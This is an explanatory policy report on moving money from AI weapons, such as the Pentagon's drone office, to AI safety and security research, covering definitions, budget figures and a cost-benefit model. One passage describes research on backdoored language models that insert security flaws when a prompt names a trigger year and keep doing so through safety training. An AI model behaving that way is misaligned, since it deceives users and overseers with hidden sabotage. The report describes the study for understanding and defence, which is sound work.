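# Should money move from AI weapons to AI safety and security research?

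## What AI weapons, safety research and security research are

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise requires human judgment, such as recognising a vehicle in a photograph, writing a computer program or planning a route. Most current systems learn from large amounts of data, and their makers often cannot explain why a system gave a particular answer. Armed forces buy AI for weapons, above all for drones that can find and follow targets. Governments, companies and charities also fund research on keeping AI systems reliable and away from people who would misuse them, but governments spend far less on this research than on the weapons. The Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for a single office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS.

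The proposal is to move some of the money spent on AI weapons to AI safety and security research. Whether that is wise depends on facts about budgets, warfare and research, and also on what counts as a weapon or as safety. A broad definition of either can change the apparent funding gap by billions of dollars.

### Four kinds of spending

An AI weapon is a weapon in which AI finds, selects or attacks targets, or steers the weapon or a swarm of them. It is still an AI weapon if a person approves each strike. For example, the American company Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets and hunt in coordinated groups, but an operator reportedly makes the final call on each attack, according to Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

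Official definitions are narrower. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and attack targets on its own once switched on. If it attacks only what an operator has picked, it is semi-autonomous. The operator may pick a group, such as one particular formation of tanks, but "any tank of this model" is too broad. United Nations transcripts of talks on these weapons record a similar understanding: a machine that chooses its own targets within a class still counts as autonomous. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) also uses the absence of a human decision as a criterion. After more than a decade, the 128 parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons agreed on the basic elements of a definition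 on 4 September 2026, as Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported.

All these tests depend on what the human does. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, notes that the Pentagon's categories follow the operator's role, however sophisticated the machine is. That helps a lawyer work out who is responsible for a death, but it is a poor way to measure spending on AI weapons. An Altius costs the same whether or not the operator has to press a button, and a change in standing orders could move the whole fleet from "semi-autonomous" to "autonomous" without any change in spending. The tests also include weapons with little modern AI, such as Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990 and follows simple tracking rules to find enemy radar and dive on it.

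Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, propose a test that fits budgets better. It covers systems that meet two conditions. The system must need machine learning to work, in a way that brings the typical failures of machine learning, such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar terrain. The machine learning must also contribute to decisions about lethal force, with or without human oversight. This report's definition of an AI weapon is similar but excludes software that only gives advice.

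Such software belongs to military AI, which covers every use of AI by armed forces, including weapons. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a use outside the weapons category, in which AI helps to manage the classification of secret material. The Maven Smart System, American software for intelligence and targeting that became a permanent Pentagon programme in March 2026, is harder to classify. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Project Maven among the systems that meet their test. The CSIS analysts would go further and rewrite the directive to count as a weapon any software that can select and attack targets by itself. This report counts software as part of an AI weapon if it steers weapons, for example by commanding a swarm. Software that only informs people, such as by showing an officer possible targets and leaving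 the attack to other people and machines, is military AI but not part of a weapon. Maven mostly informs people, so a count of weapons money that leaves it out errs on the low side.

AI safety research aims to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend, and to measure and reduce the harm they could cause. For example, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. This hidden behaviour survived the standard safety training of the time, which showed that such training could leave a planted fault in place.

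AI security research studies how to protect AI systems from theft, tampering and misuse, and how to defend society against attacks that use AI. For example, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND, lists 38 ways to steal the numbers that make up a trained model and describes the defences a laboratory would need against increasingly skilled thieves.

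### Four hard cases

In the cases below, a dollar belongs to the category of what it directly buys, regardless of the buyer's motives or how others may later use the result.

An interceptor that spots attack drones on their way to a city and rams them is an AI weapon, because software finds the target and steers the machine into it. Journalists who cover the field also call such systems weapons; Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, writes of "weapons that can take out drones". The Pentagon lets some defensive systems skip the review by senior officials that other autonomous weapons need, if they are supervised and attack only objects, to protect a staffed base or a crewed ship from a sudden or massed attack. Its directive still classes them as autonomous weapon systems. Anyone who wants to cut AI weapons but keep the city's air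 defence has to specify "offensive AI weapons" and then separate offensive from defensive spending in the accounts. That is hard because the two are managed together. In 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created one manager for both offensive and defensive unmanned systems, as Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management*.

A tool that finds software flaws intruders could exploit is a dangerous capability, but it is not an AI weapon because it doesn't steer anything towards a physical target. The Pentagon also leaves cyber capabilities out of Directive 3000.09. Whether money for such a tool counts as AI security research depends on what is done with the flaws it finds. Between 2023 and 2025 the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in which teams built systems to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software. That is security research, even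 though a defence budget paid for it. If an agency buys such a tool so that it can keep the flaws secret and use them to break into foreign networks, the purchase is military AI.

The rule can't classify some purchases. Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, which both spies on foreign networks and protects American ones, uses Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. Nobody outside the agency can tell which job the model does, so an accurate tally would list such contracts separately.

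The case most open to abuse is a Pentagon project to make target recognition more reliable. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a model that learned its targets in forests and then misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Fixing that fault literally meets the definition of safety research, because it makes an AI system do what its users intend, but the money directly buys a weapon that hits more of its intended targets. In its directive, the Pentagon explains that minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not avoiding risk by never firing. The project therefore belongs under AI weapons as assurance, which means testing and evidence that a system will work as intended in the conditions where soldiers will use it. It would count as safety research if its results were general and other people could use them, as with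 a published method for detecting when any image classifier is given images it can't reliably classify.

Better target recognition may well mean fewer dead civilians, which is a reason to fund it. But that funding should not count as money moved out of weapons, because the Pentagon could then meet a demand for reallocation by renaming its existing test budgets.

The last example is a method that makes any model follow orders better. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it for modern neural networks in 2017, with safety as a main motive, and OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT. It counts as AI safety research because the money pays for a general method and not a weapon. Armed forces also want models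 that follow orders well. President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 on AI in national security calls for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026). A model that obeys well is safer in a hospital and more useful in a command post, and the method does not determine whose orders it will follow, so money spent on safety research can also add to military power.

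### Where the argument came from

Both halves of the argument go back to 2015 and to the Future of Life Institute, then a small, volunteer-run non-profit. In the first days of January, the institute brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico. On 11 January, leading researchers signed its open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), as Galef announced in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). The signatories observed that the field had so far worked on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose". They asked for more research on making increasingly capable systems robust and beneficial: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." A companion document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), gave examples of such work. On 15 January, Elon Musk, one of the signatories, announced $10 million for research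 grants, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

The other letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), was presented on 28 July at an AI conference in Buenos Aires by Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, computer scientists who had also signed in January. *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) reports that over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed by the next day. The signatories argued that autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so once one major power pushes ahead, others will follow, mass production will make the weapons cheap, and they will reach terrorists and dictators. They also feared a public backlash that would deprive society of the benefits of AI. They wanted a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". That wording would allow the city's interceptor and probably the Altius too, as long as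 an operator approves each attack.

The signatories did not propose in either letter to pay for research out of weapons budgets. Conn (2015) was the first to compare the two sums, that December, in *Pentagon Seeks $12 -$15 Billion for AI Weapons Research*, which contrasted the Pentagon's plans with the $1 billion that Musk and others had just pledged to OpenAI, a new non-profit. AI weapons were only one part of the Pentagon figure, which came from a Reuters report describing money for "war gaming, experimentation and the demonstration of new technologies". Conn also counted the OpenAI pledge as money for safe AI, a label that soon became wrong as OpenAI went on to build some of the most capable AI systems in the world.

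### The argument in five premises

Put in full, the case for moving the money runs as follows.

1. AI safety and security research are underfunded for the risk they address.
2. More money for them would reduce that risk.
3. Money for AI weapons speeds up dangerous capabilities.
4. The country that moved the money would not lose more security than it gained.
5. A government can actually make the transfer.

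People who defend or attack this argument often treat three claims as one: that safety and security research should get more money, that AI weapons should get less, and that the weapons budget should fund the research. These claims need different premises, and a person can consistently accept the first and reject the other two.

The claim that research should get more money rests on premises 1 and 2, provided the gain is worth the cost. A legislator who accepts both could fund the research through taxes, borrowing or cuts to an unrelated programme, and leave drone contracts unchanged. The claim that weapons should get less money needs premise 4 and a reason to want the cut. Premise 3 gives one reason, but there are others. For example, the ICRC wants states to negotiate a treaty against unacceptable autonomous weapons on humanitarian grounds, which don't depend on whether research gets more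 funding.

The case for a transfer requires more than the case for either. It could still hold if premise 3 were false. If a million dollars buys more protection when spent on research than on drones, moving it is a gain even if the drones never sped up anything dangerous. But then the AI weapons budget is only one possible source, and its critics would have to explain why the money should not come from fighter jets or farm subsidies. The reason to single out AI weapons is the belief that spending on them makes the problem worse, so that moving each dollar helps both by cutting that spending and by funding research.

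Many people accept part of the argument for moving the money but not its conclusion. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written for philanthropic donors, calls the risks of AI-enabled warfare under-studied and under-funded and names military competition as a possible threat to long-term AI safety. Those claims cover much of premise 3 and a version of premise 1 limited to one part of the field. But the report recommends using private money to fund research on strategic risks and confidence-building measures between states, and advises against concentrating on a legally binding ban.

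In June 2026, the US Senate's Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require human judgment, fail-safe controls and realistic testing for autonomous weapons, but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill would give much of the checking to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds that year.

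## How much is spent on each

For fiscal 2026, the US budget year that ended on 30 September, DAWG received $225.9 million. Congress allotted up to $10 million to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. These are the firmest figures on either side, because Congress had already provided the money. Most of the larger sums in the debate are requests, pledges or estimates, and many include things other than AI weapons or safety research.

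### What the Pentagon asked for

In 2025 the Pentagon set up DAWG, an office that absorbed Replicator, a Biden-era plan to field thousands of cheap drones. The request for Replicator was $500 million for fiscal 2025, according to Task & Purpose. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for DAWG in fiscal 2027, about 242 times what the office had received the year before. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, $1 billion of that was in the ordinary budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority, outside the yearly spending bills.

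DAWG's 242-fold growth partly reflects a decision to put drone money under one office. The armed services were already buying drones, so the increase is smaller when all Pentagon drone money is counted. For 2026, officials sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. For 2027, the Department of War's *Overview* (2026), the Pentagon's guide to its budget under its secondary name, lists $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems and $20.6 billion for counter-drone work. The request for drones therefore rose about fourfold, and the request for counter-drone work rose between six and seven times.

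These similar figures are easy to double count. At the April briefing, officials described the same plan as $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and logistics under attack, plus $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as uncrewed combat aircraft. Both versions total $74.6 billion. They appear to be the same money sorted in two ways, so adding DAWG's $53.6 billion to the $54.0 billion for autonomous systems would count $39.2 billion twice.

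The Pentagon also requested $58.5 billion for AI and for the networks that link its forces. Most of that would pay for computing infrastructure rather than weapons. The Department of War puts $46.0 billion into this infrastructure, which it calls the "AI Arsenal" and which DefenseScoop says includes supercomputers and secure data centres. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) lists only $29.5 billion for the AI Arsenal, possibly because its analysts counted equipment purchases and research but left out construction and running costs. Of the rest of the request, $6.8 billion would go to adding AI to existing equipment and office systems, $2.3 billion to Maven and a related targeting network, and $2.2 billion to research on AI techniques for both military and business purposes.

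### Research, purchases and running costs

The whole $54.6 billion for DAWG is classified as research and development, which could mislead anyone comparing it with spending on AI safety research. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who directs force structure and resources for the Pentagon's Joint Staff, defended the label by saying that drone designs change within weeks. He said the Pentagon can buy equipment with research money, but typically not a large lot of one item. DAWG would buy small batches, test them and move on to the next version.

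A Pentagon official gave Task & Purpose a much broader list. According to the official, the $53.6 billion covers "all unmanned efforts across procurement, operations and maintenance, training, sustainment, and enabling capabilities". The Department of War's own breakdown has only two parts:

- $39.2 billion for buying autonomous systems, expanding the factories that make them and developing "advanced capabilities";
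- $14.4 billion for developing and deploying defences against drones.

It does not separate the cost of developing a better drone from the cost of buying one, training its crew or shipping it to the Pacific. Outsiders can't easily work out the split either. DAWG's chief, Lieutenant General Steven Marks, told a conference in September 2026 that all of DAWG's systems are classified, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026).

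The $53.6 billion therefore doesn't measure spending on AI weapons. It includes spare parts, training and probably many drones that a person steers by radio without AI. More than a quarter would pay for defences, which include AI weapons, like the interceptor that rams attack drones, but also jammers and radars. DAWG's budget also leaves out AI weapons that the services buy themselves. For example, the House Appropriations Committee's 2027 bill gives $977 million to uncrewed combat aircraft that will fly alongside crewed fighters, almost as much as it gives DAWG.

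DAWG could take up to five years to spend the reconciliation money, or two if it had to hurry. Spread over five years, the money would average $10.7 billion a year. The plan was to spend more in the early years and less later, to keep production lines open without making too many drones.

### What Congress has done with the request

Congress authorises defence programmes in one law and funds them in another. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved an authorisation of $1.00 billion for DAWG, and in July the House passed a bill that would authorise the same amount. Both match the request in the ordinary budget and include none of the reconciliation money. The Senate committee also wanted to limit DAWG's access to its funds until the Pentagon delivered reports required by earlier laws, according to the Congressional Research Service.

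The spending bills differ more. The House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) provides $1 billion for DAWG and $1.4 billion for the task force that coordinates defences against small drones. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed more. Its *Defense, 2027* describes $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including "additional discretionary funding of $3 billion" for DAWG, spread across the services. If "additional" means on top of the $1 billion in the ordinary request, DAWG would get $4 billion; otherwise it would get $3 billion. Either amount is less than 8 per cent of what the Pentagon wanted.

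In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee objected to paying for lasting needs with one-time money, but it was not trying to restrain drone spending. It noted that almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the law's defence money. The committee's bill moves nearly $69 billion of the defence request from reconciliation into the yearly budget, including DAWG's increase.

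Congress looks unlikely to provide the rest of the requested money. In September, Marks said he didn't know whether DAWG would get the full $53.6 billion and worried that it would lose momentum if it didn't get "something". On 23 November, Beinart (2026, *Coons*) reported that Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, thought Congress was out of time for reconciliation. The House and Senate had still not agreed on the spending law.

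The House and Senate have agreed on the policy bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, and The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) put its total at $1.141 trillion. The bill provides no money, so DAWG's 2027 budget still depends on a compromise between the House's $1 billion and the Senate's $3 billion or $4 billion.

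Congress can't move $53.6 billion from AI weapons to research because it never provided that money. DAWG's "$54 billion budget" was a request, and only a small fraction of it is available to redirect. The Pentagon may still find more money for drones elsewhere. Smith (2026), in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*, reported that if reconciliation failed, officials would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect spending on cheap drones and autonomous systems.

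### Safety and security research

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, and was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. Its $10 million for 2026 was a ceiling, so the actual figure may be lower. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give the centre a permanent basis in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. As with DAWG, the authorisation would not itself provide any money.

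Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, called that amount "insufficient" for the centre's duties. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but wanted to settle it later to avoid endangering the bill. Neither man suggested taking the money from the Pentagon.

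CAISI's budget understates what the US government spends on safety and security research, but a better total is hard to calculate. The defence research agency DARPA, which ran the contest for repairing software flaws, would get $5.1 billion under the House bill, for everything from materials to microchips. The Pentagon asked for $20.5 billion for "cyberspace activities", which range from protecting its networks to disrupting other countries' hackers. Only part of each sum would count as AI security research, so including all of either would greatly overstate US spending on the field. The House Science Committee also backed a national store of computing power and data for AI researchers, which Obernolte said would help build "safe and trustworthy AI". But it would serve AI research of every kind, and the share going to safety would depend on who applies.

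The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and funds outside research, said in 2025 that its budget was £66 million a year, or nearly $90 million. That is about nine times CAISI's ceiling, from a much smaller economy. In 2024, Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its AI safety institute, an average of about US$7 million a year. These bodies combine testing, research and advice to ministers in different proportions, so their budgets don't go entirely to research either.

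Private donors matter more in this field than in most areas of security. The largest has been Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months, four times CAISI's 2026 ceiling. The $40 million is a minimum for philanthropy in 2025 because it excludes the funder's other grants and all other donors.

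A firm total for either 2025 or 2026 would require counting individual grants under one definition of safety, and donors often publish grants months after making them. Large pledges make the total even harder to estimate. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to health and to technical work on making society resilient to AI. It did not say how much would go to each or by when. Counting the whole pledge as safety spending for 2025 would give a figure far larger than any other here, even though most of the money may go to health.

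Adding the budgets of several funders also risks counting the same money more than once. In July 2025, the British institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for safety research. Its backers included the Canadian institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences and the companies Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The same grant could therefore appear in British, Canadian, philanthropic and corporate totals.

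The companies that build the most capable models probably spend more on safety than CAISI does, since a team of a few dozen well-paid researchers would cost more than $10 million a year. But they don't publish safety budgets that outsiders could add up, and safety spending is hard to separate from other spending. The cost of reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, could count as either safety or product development. Companies' announcements aren't a reliable measure of spending either. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on how to control highly capable AI. The following year, *Fortune* reported that the team never received it, citing people familiar with the matter.

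### China and Europe

China publishes a total for defence, about 1.78 trillion yuan ($246 billion) in 2025, but no figure for AI weapons. The best-known outside estimate comes from *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), in which Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University examined 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment from 2020. They concluded that the armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The estimate excludes secret purchases, because it uses only public contracts, and it covers all military AI, including logistics and maintenance as well as weapons. It also predates the mass use of drones in Ukraine. No reliable public figure exists for China's current spending on AI weapons or on safety research, which is spread over universities, state laboratories and companies, so any claim that China outspends the United States on either is guesswork.

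In Europe, spending on AI weapons is split among national budgets. The European Defence Fund, through which the EU pays for joint military research and development, has nearly €8 billion for 2021 to 2027, but that covers all kinds of equipment. The fund's rules exclude lethal autonomous weapons that don't allow meaningful human control over decisions to attack people. Anyone estimating a European total for AI weapons would have to add up national contracts, and governments rarely specify in these how much of a drone's price is for its software.

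In its 2025 defence review, the British government promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems during the current parliament, which can last until 2029. Over five years, that is about £800 million a year, roughly twelve times the AI Security Institute's £66 million. Like the American figure for weapons, the British one is planned spending and includes drones with little or no AI.

### Comparing the sums

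The funding ratio between the same two American offices can be 23 to 1 or more than 5,000 to 1, depending on which stage of the budget a writer uses.

| Money for DAWG | Money for CAISI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $225.9 million received, 2026 | up to $10 million provided, 2026 | 23 to 1 |
| $1 billion in the House spending bill, 2027 | $20 million in the House Science bill, 2027 | 50 to 1 |
| $1 billion in the House spending bill, 2027 | up to $10 million provided, 2026 | 100 to 1 |
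| $3 billion or $4 billion in the Senate spending bill, 2027 | $20 million in the House Science bill, 2027 | 150 or 200 to 1 |
| $54.6 billion requested, 2027 | up to $10 million provided, 2026 | 5,460 to 1 |

The last ratio is the most dramatic but the least useful, because it compares a request that Congress has largely declined to fund with money that Congress provided a year earlier, and treats a sum meant to last up to five years as if it were for one year. The 100 to 1 ratio also mixes years, since it includes DAWG's proposed increase but keeps CAISI's funding at its old level. If both House proposals became law in full, the ratio for 2027 would be 50 to 1.

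None of these figures is the ratio of all spending on AI weapons to all spending on AI safety. DAWG is one of several buyers of AI weapons, and it also buys other things. CAISI is a small agency that mostly tests models and helps set standards, while charities, companies and other governments pay for much of the research in the field. The ratio changes greatly depending on what is counted. If DAWG's budget is replaced with the $13.4 billion that the Pentagon sought for all autonomous systems in 2026, 23 to 1 becomes 1,340 to 1. If the British institute's budget is instead added to CAISI's, the original ratio falls to little more than 2 to 1, although a fair comparison would then also have to count British spending on drones.

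A fair comparison uses the same country, the same year, the same stage of the budget and the same kind of spending. The 23 to 1 ratio for 2026 is the best of the five because it meets the first three conditions, though it compares only two offices. It doesn't meet the fourth, because drones need factories, fuel and crews, while research needs mostly salaries and computing. Comparing research with research would be better. The Pentagon's request of $2.2 billion for AI research is 110 times the $20 million proposed for CAISI, but some of the Pentagon's money might go to making AI more reliable, and the budget guide doesn't list that amount separately.

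Even a perfectly measured ratio would not show that safety gets too little. The United States spends far more on aircraft carriers than on weather forecasting, but that alone doesn't justify cutting carriers. The sums are more useful for working out how a transfer would change each budget. One per cent of DAWG's $1 billion in the House bill, or $10 million, would equal CAISI's ceiling for 2026. Eight per cent, or $80 million, would raise CAISI's budget from the proposed $20 million to the $100 million that Obernolte suggested. DAWG would keep $920 million, still about four times what it received in 2026, and the ratio between the two budgets would fall from 50 to 1 to about 9 to 1.

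## The cost-benefit case for spending more on AI safety

Testing whether AI safety research is underfunded requires an estimate of how much harm the next dollar of research would prevent. Charles Jones, a professor at Stanford, attempted this with the standard tools of economics in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). He concluded that the United States should probably spend at least 1 per cent of its GDP every year for a decade on reducing the chance that AI kills everyone. Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, put that at more than $310 billion a year, or about 31,000 times CAISI's funding ceiling for 2026.

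### Putting a price on the risk

American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000. Jones took the idea from Covid-19, when Americans gave up economic activity worth nearly 4 per cent of GDP to limit a disease with a death rate of around 0.3 per cent. He argues that people have already paid a great deal to avoid a risk of this kind, but not that 4 per cent was the right amount.

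His model has one decision-maker who stands for the whole population and cares only about people alive today.

1. The decision-maker divides income (y) between consumption (c) and safety spending (x).
2. After a period of about ten years, AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The probability that it does, δ(x), falls as safety spending rises.
3. The decision-maker chooses x to make u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV as large as possible. Here u(c) is the benefit of consuming now, V is the value of the rest of life, and β discounts the future slightly.
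4. At the best x, giving up one more dollar of consumption costs exactly as much as the extra chance of survival is worth: u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV.

If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the last condition becomes:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of life, $10 million, is measured in years of consumption and comes to about 180, since an average American consumes $56,000 a year. In a simple case, Jones assumes a risk of 1 per cent and an effectiveness of 0.01, so 1 per cent more spending would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.9999 per cent. Multiplying 0.01 × 1% × 180 gives 1.8 per cent of GDP.

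The full model lets effectiveness change as spending grows. In the baseline, half of the 1 per cent risk remains however much is spent, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Under these assumptions, Jones finds that the best amount to spend is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year, which would bring the risk down to 0.67 per cent. He also changes the inputs one at a time.

| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
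|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk, not half | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million, not $10 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count too, in numbers equal to today's population | 29.5% |

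When spending is more effective, the best budget can be smaller. If spending a year's GDP would remove four-fifths of the removable risk, the best amount to spend is lower than in the baseline, because less money is needed to remove most of that risk.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including a risk between 0 and 2 per cent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65.1 per cent of the simulations and zero in 33.1 per cent, so it was rarely in between. When he allowed risks of up to 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent of GDP, and the share of simulations in which the best amount was zero fell to 12.8 per cent.

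### How much risk a dollar removes

The best amount to spend is zero when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones tests for this by multiplying the effectiveness of spending by the value of the lives it could save. A result below 1 means the country should spend nothing. Under the baseline assumptions, the result is about 3. It falls to 0.6 if spending is a fifth as effective, or if it can remove only a fifth as much of the risk. It falls to 0.3 if the risk is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

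The evidence is better for some inputs than for others. Agencies have put a price on preventing a death for decades, and surveys at least record what AI researchers think the risk is. For effectiveness, Jones assumes a value. He calls 0.01 plausible, and in his simulations, spending a year's GDP would remove anywhere from 0 to 99 per cent of the removable risk. In about half of the simulations, it would remove at least half. He cites no research on AI safety to support this range. With the other inputs at their baseline values, the best amount to spend is zero if a year's GDP would remove less than about a sixth of the removable risk.

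The percentages also look too high at Jones's own value of $10 million per life. Spending 15.8 per cent of $85,000 every year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It would lower each person's chance of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000. The plan would cost about four times its benefit, so it can't be the best one.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption but treats ten years of spending as a single unit, which makes the benefits look ten times too large relative to the costs. With consistent units and spending spread over ten years, the simple case gives about 0.18 per cent of GDP a year (still some $56 billion) instead of 1.8 per cent. But the baseline gives zero, because the first dollar of spending would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

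This doesn't show that CAISI has enough money. Jones's baseline assumes that spending a year's GDP, around $30 trillion, would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, and that the first few million dollars would lower it at a similar rate. Nobody knows whether they would. For a small agency, it makes more sense to ask how much the money would have to lower the risk to pay for itself. Obernolte's amendment would have given CAISI $80 million a year more than the House Science Committee's bill. At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so $80 million pays for itself if it lowers the chance that they all die by about one in 42 million. If that chance is 1 per cent, the money has to reduce it by about one part in 420,000.

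Jones's baseline implies that $80 million would do a little less than half of that. Someone who thinks better testing could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model would expect the money to do far more. This disagreement is about what research can achieve, and economics can't settle it. No one could measure a change of one in 42 million afterwards either.

### Disputed risks and other catastrophes

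Jones's 1 per cent is lower than many AI researchers' estimates. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them in which the median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. A difference that large from wording alone suggests that respondents didn't have firm estimates. Surveys of this kind have asked about permanent and severe loss of human power as well as extinction, whereas the $10 million figure is a price for preventing death. Sceptics can reasonably put the chance of extinction well below 1 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent the optimal spending in Jones's model is zero.

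A low estimate of the risk does much less to weaken the case for a small increase. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, the extra $80 million for CAISI would have to remove about one part in 42,000 of it to be worthwhile. That is ten times the share required before, but someone who expects good research to matter might still accept it.

AI is also one of several possible catastrophes. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, considered a society that faces several at once, such as nuclear terrorism, engineered viruses and climate change, and found that preventing all of them may not be worth the cost even if preventing each one alone would be. One reason is that each programme leaves people with less to live on, so paying for the next is a greater sacrifice. If AI, pandemics and nuclear war each justified spending 15.8 per cent of GDP, the three together would take nearly half of GDP.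 Martin and Pindyck warn that judging catastrophes separately can lead to policies "far from optimal".

Jones accepts that his method would also work for asteroids or climate change. He argues that other risks, if small, would barely change his results because they would only slightly reduce the chance that people survive to benefit from AI safety. This does not address Martin and Pindyck's point that efforts to reduce different risks compete for money. Defence also competes for that money. A general could put a 1 per cent chance of a devastating war into the same formula and get an equally large budget for deterrence, including AI weapons.

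### The belief-consistency letter

*The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, addressed to policymakers and posted on an internet forum, lists Knight Lee as its only signatory. He puts American military spending at $800 billion a year and spending on AI safety at $0.1 billion, a ratio of 8,000 to 1. He argues that anyone who accepts this ratio must also believe that the risk from AI is 8,000 times smaller than the military risk.

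Lee assumes that the military threats to a country like the United States are no worse than an 8 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills one person in ten by 2100. Dividing 8 per cent by 8,000 gives a risk of 0.001 per cent for AI. He compares this with a median of 2.1 per cent among superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and 5 to 12 per cent among AI experts. He adds that to hold the 0.001 per cent figure consistently, a person must be almost certain that the experts are wrong. If there is even a 0.05 per cent chance that further study would convince you that the risk is 2 per cent, your present estimate should be at least 0.05% × 2%, or 0.001 per cent.

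The ratio is unreliable. Lee divides one country's military budget by a low estimate of worldwide safety funding. His sources put worldwide funding at $0.1 billion to $0.2 billion and the American AI Safety Institute's budget at $10 million. Depending on which of these figures he used, the ratio could range from 4,000 to 80,000.

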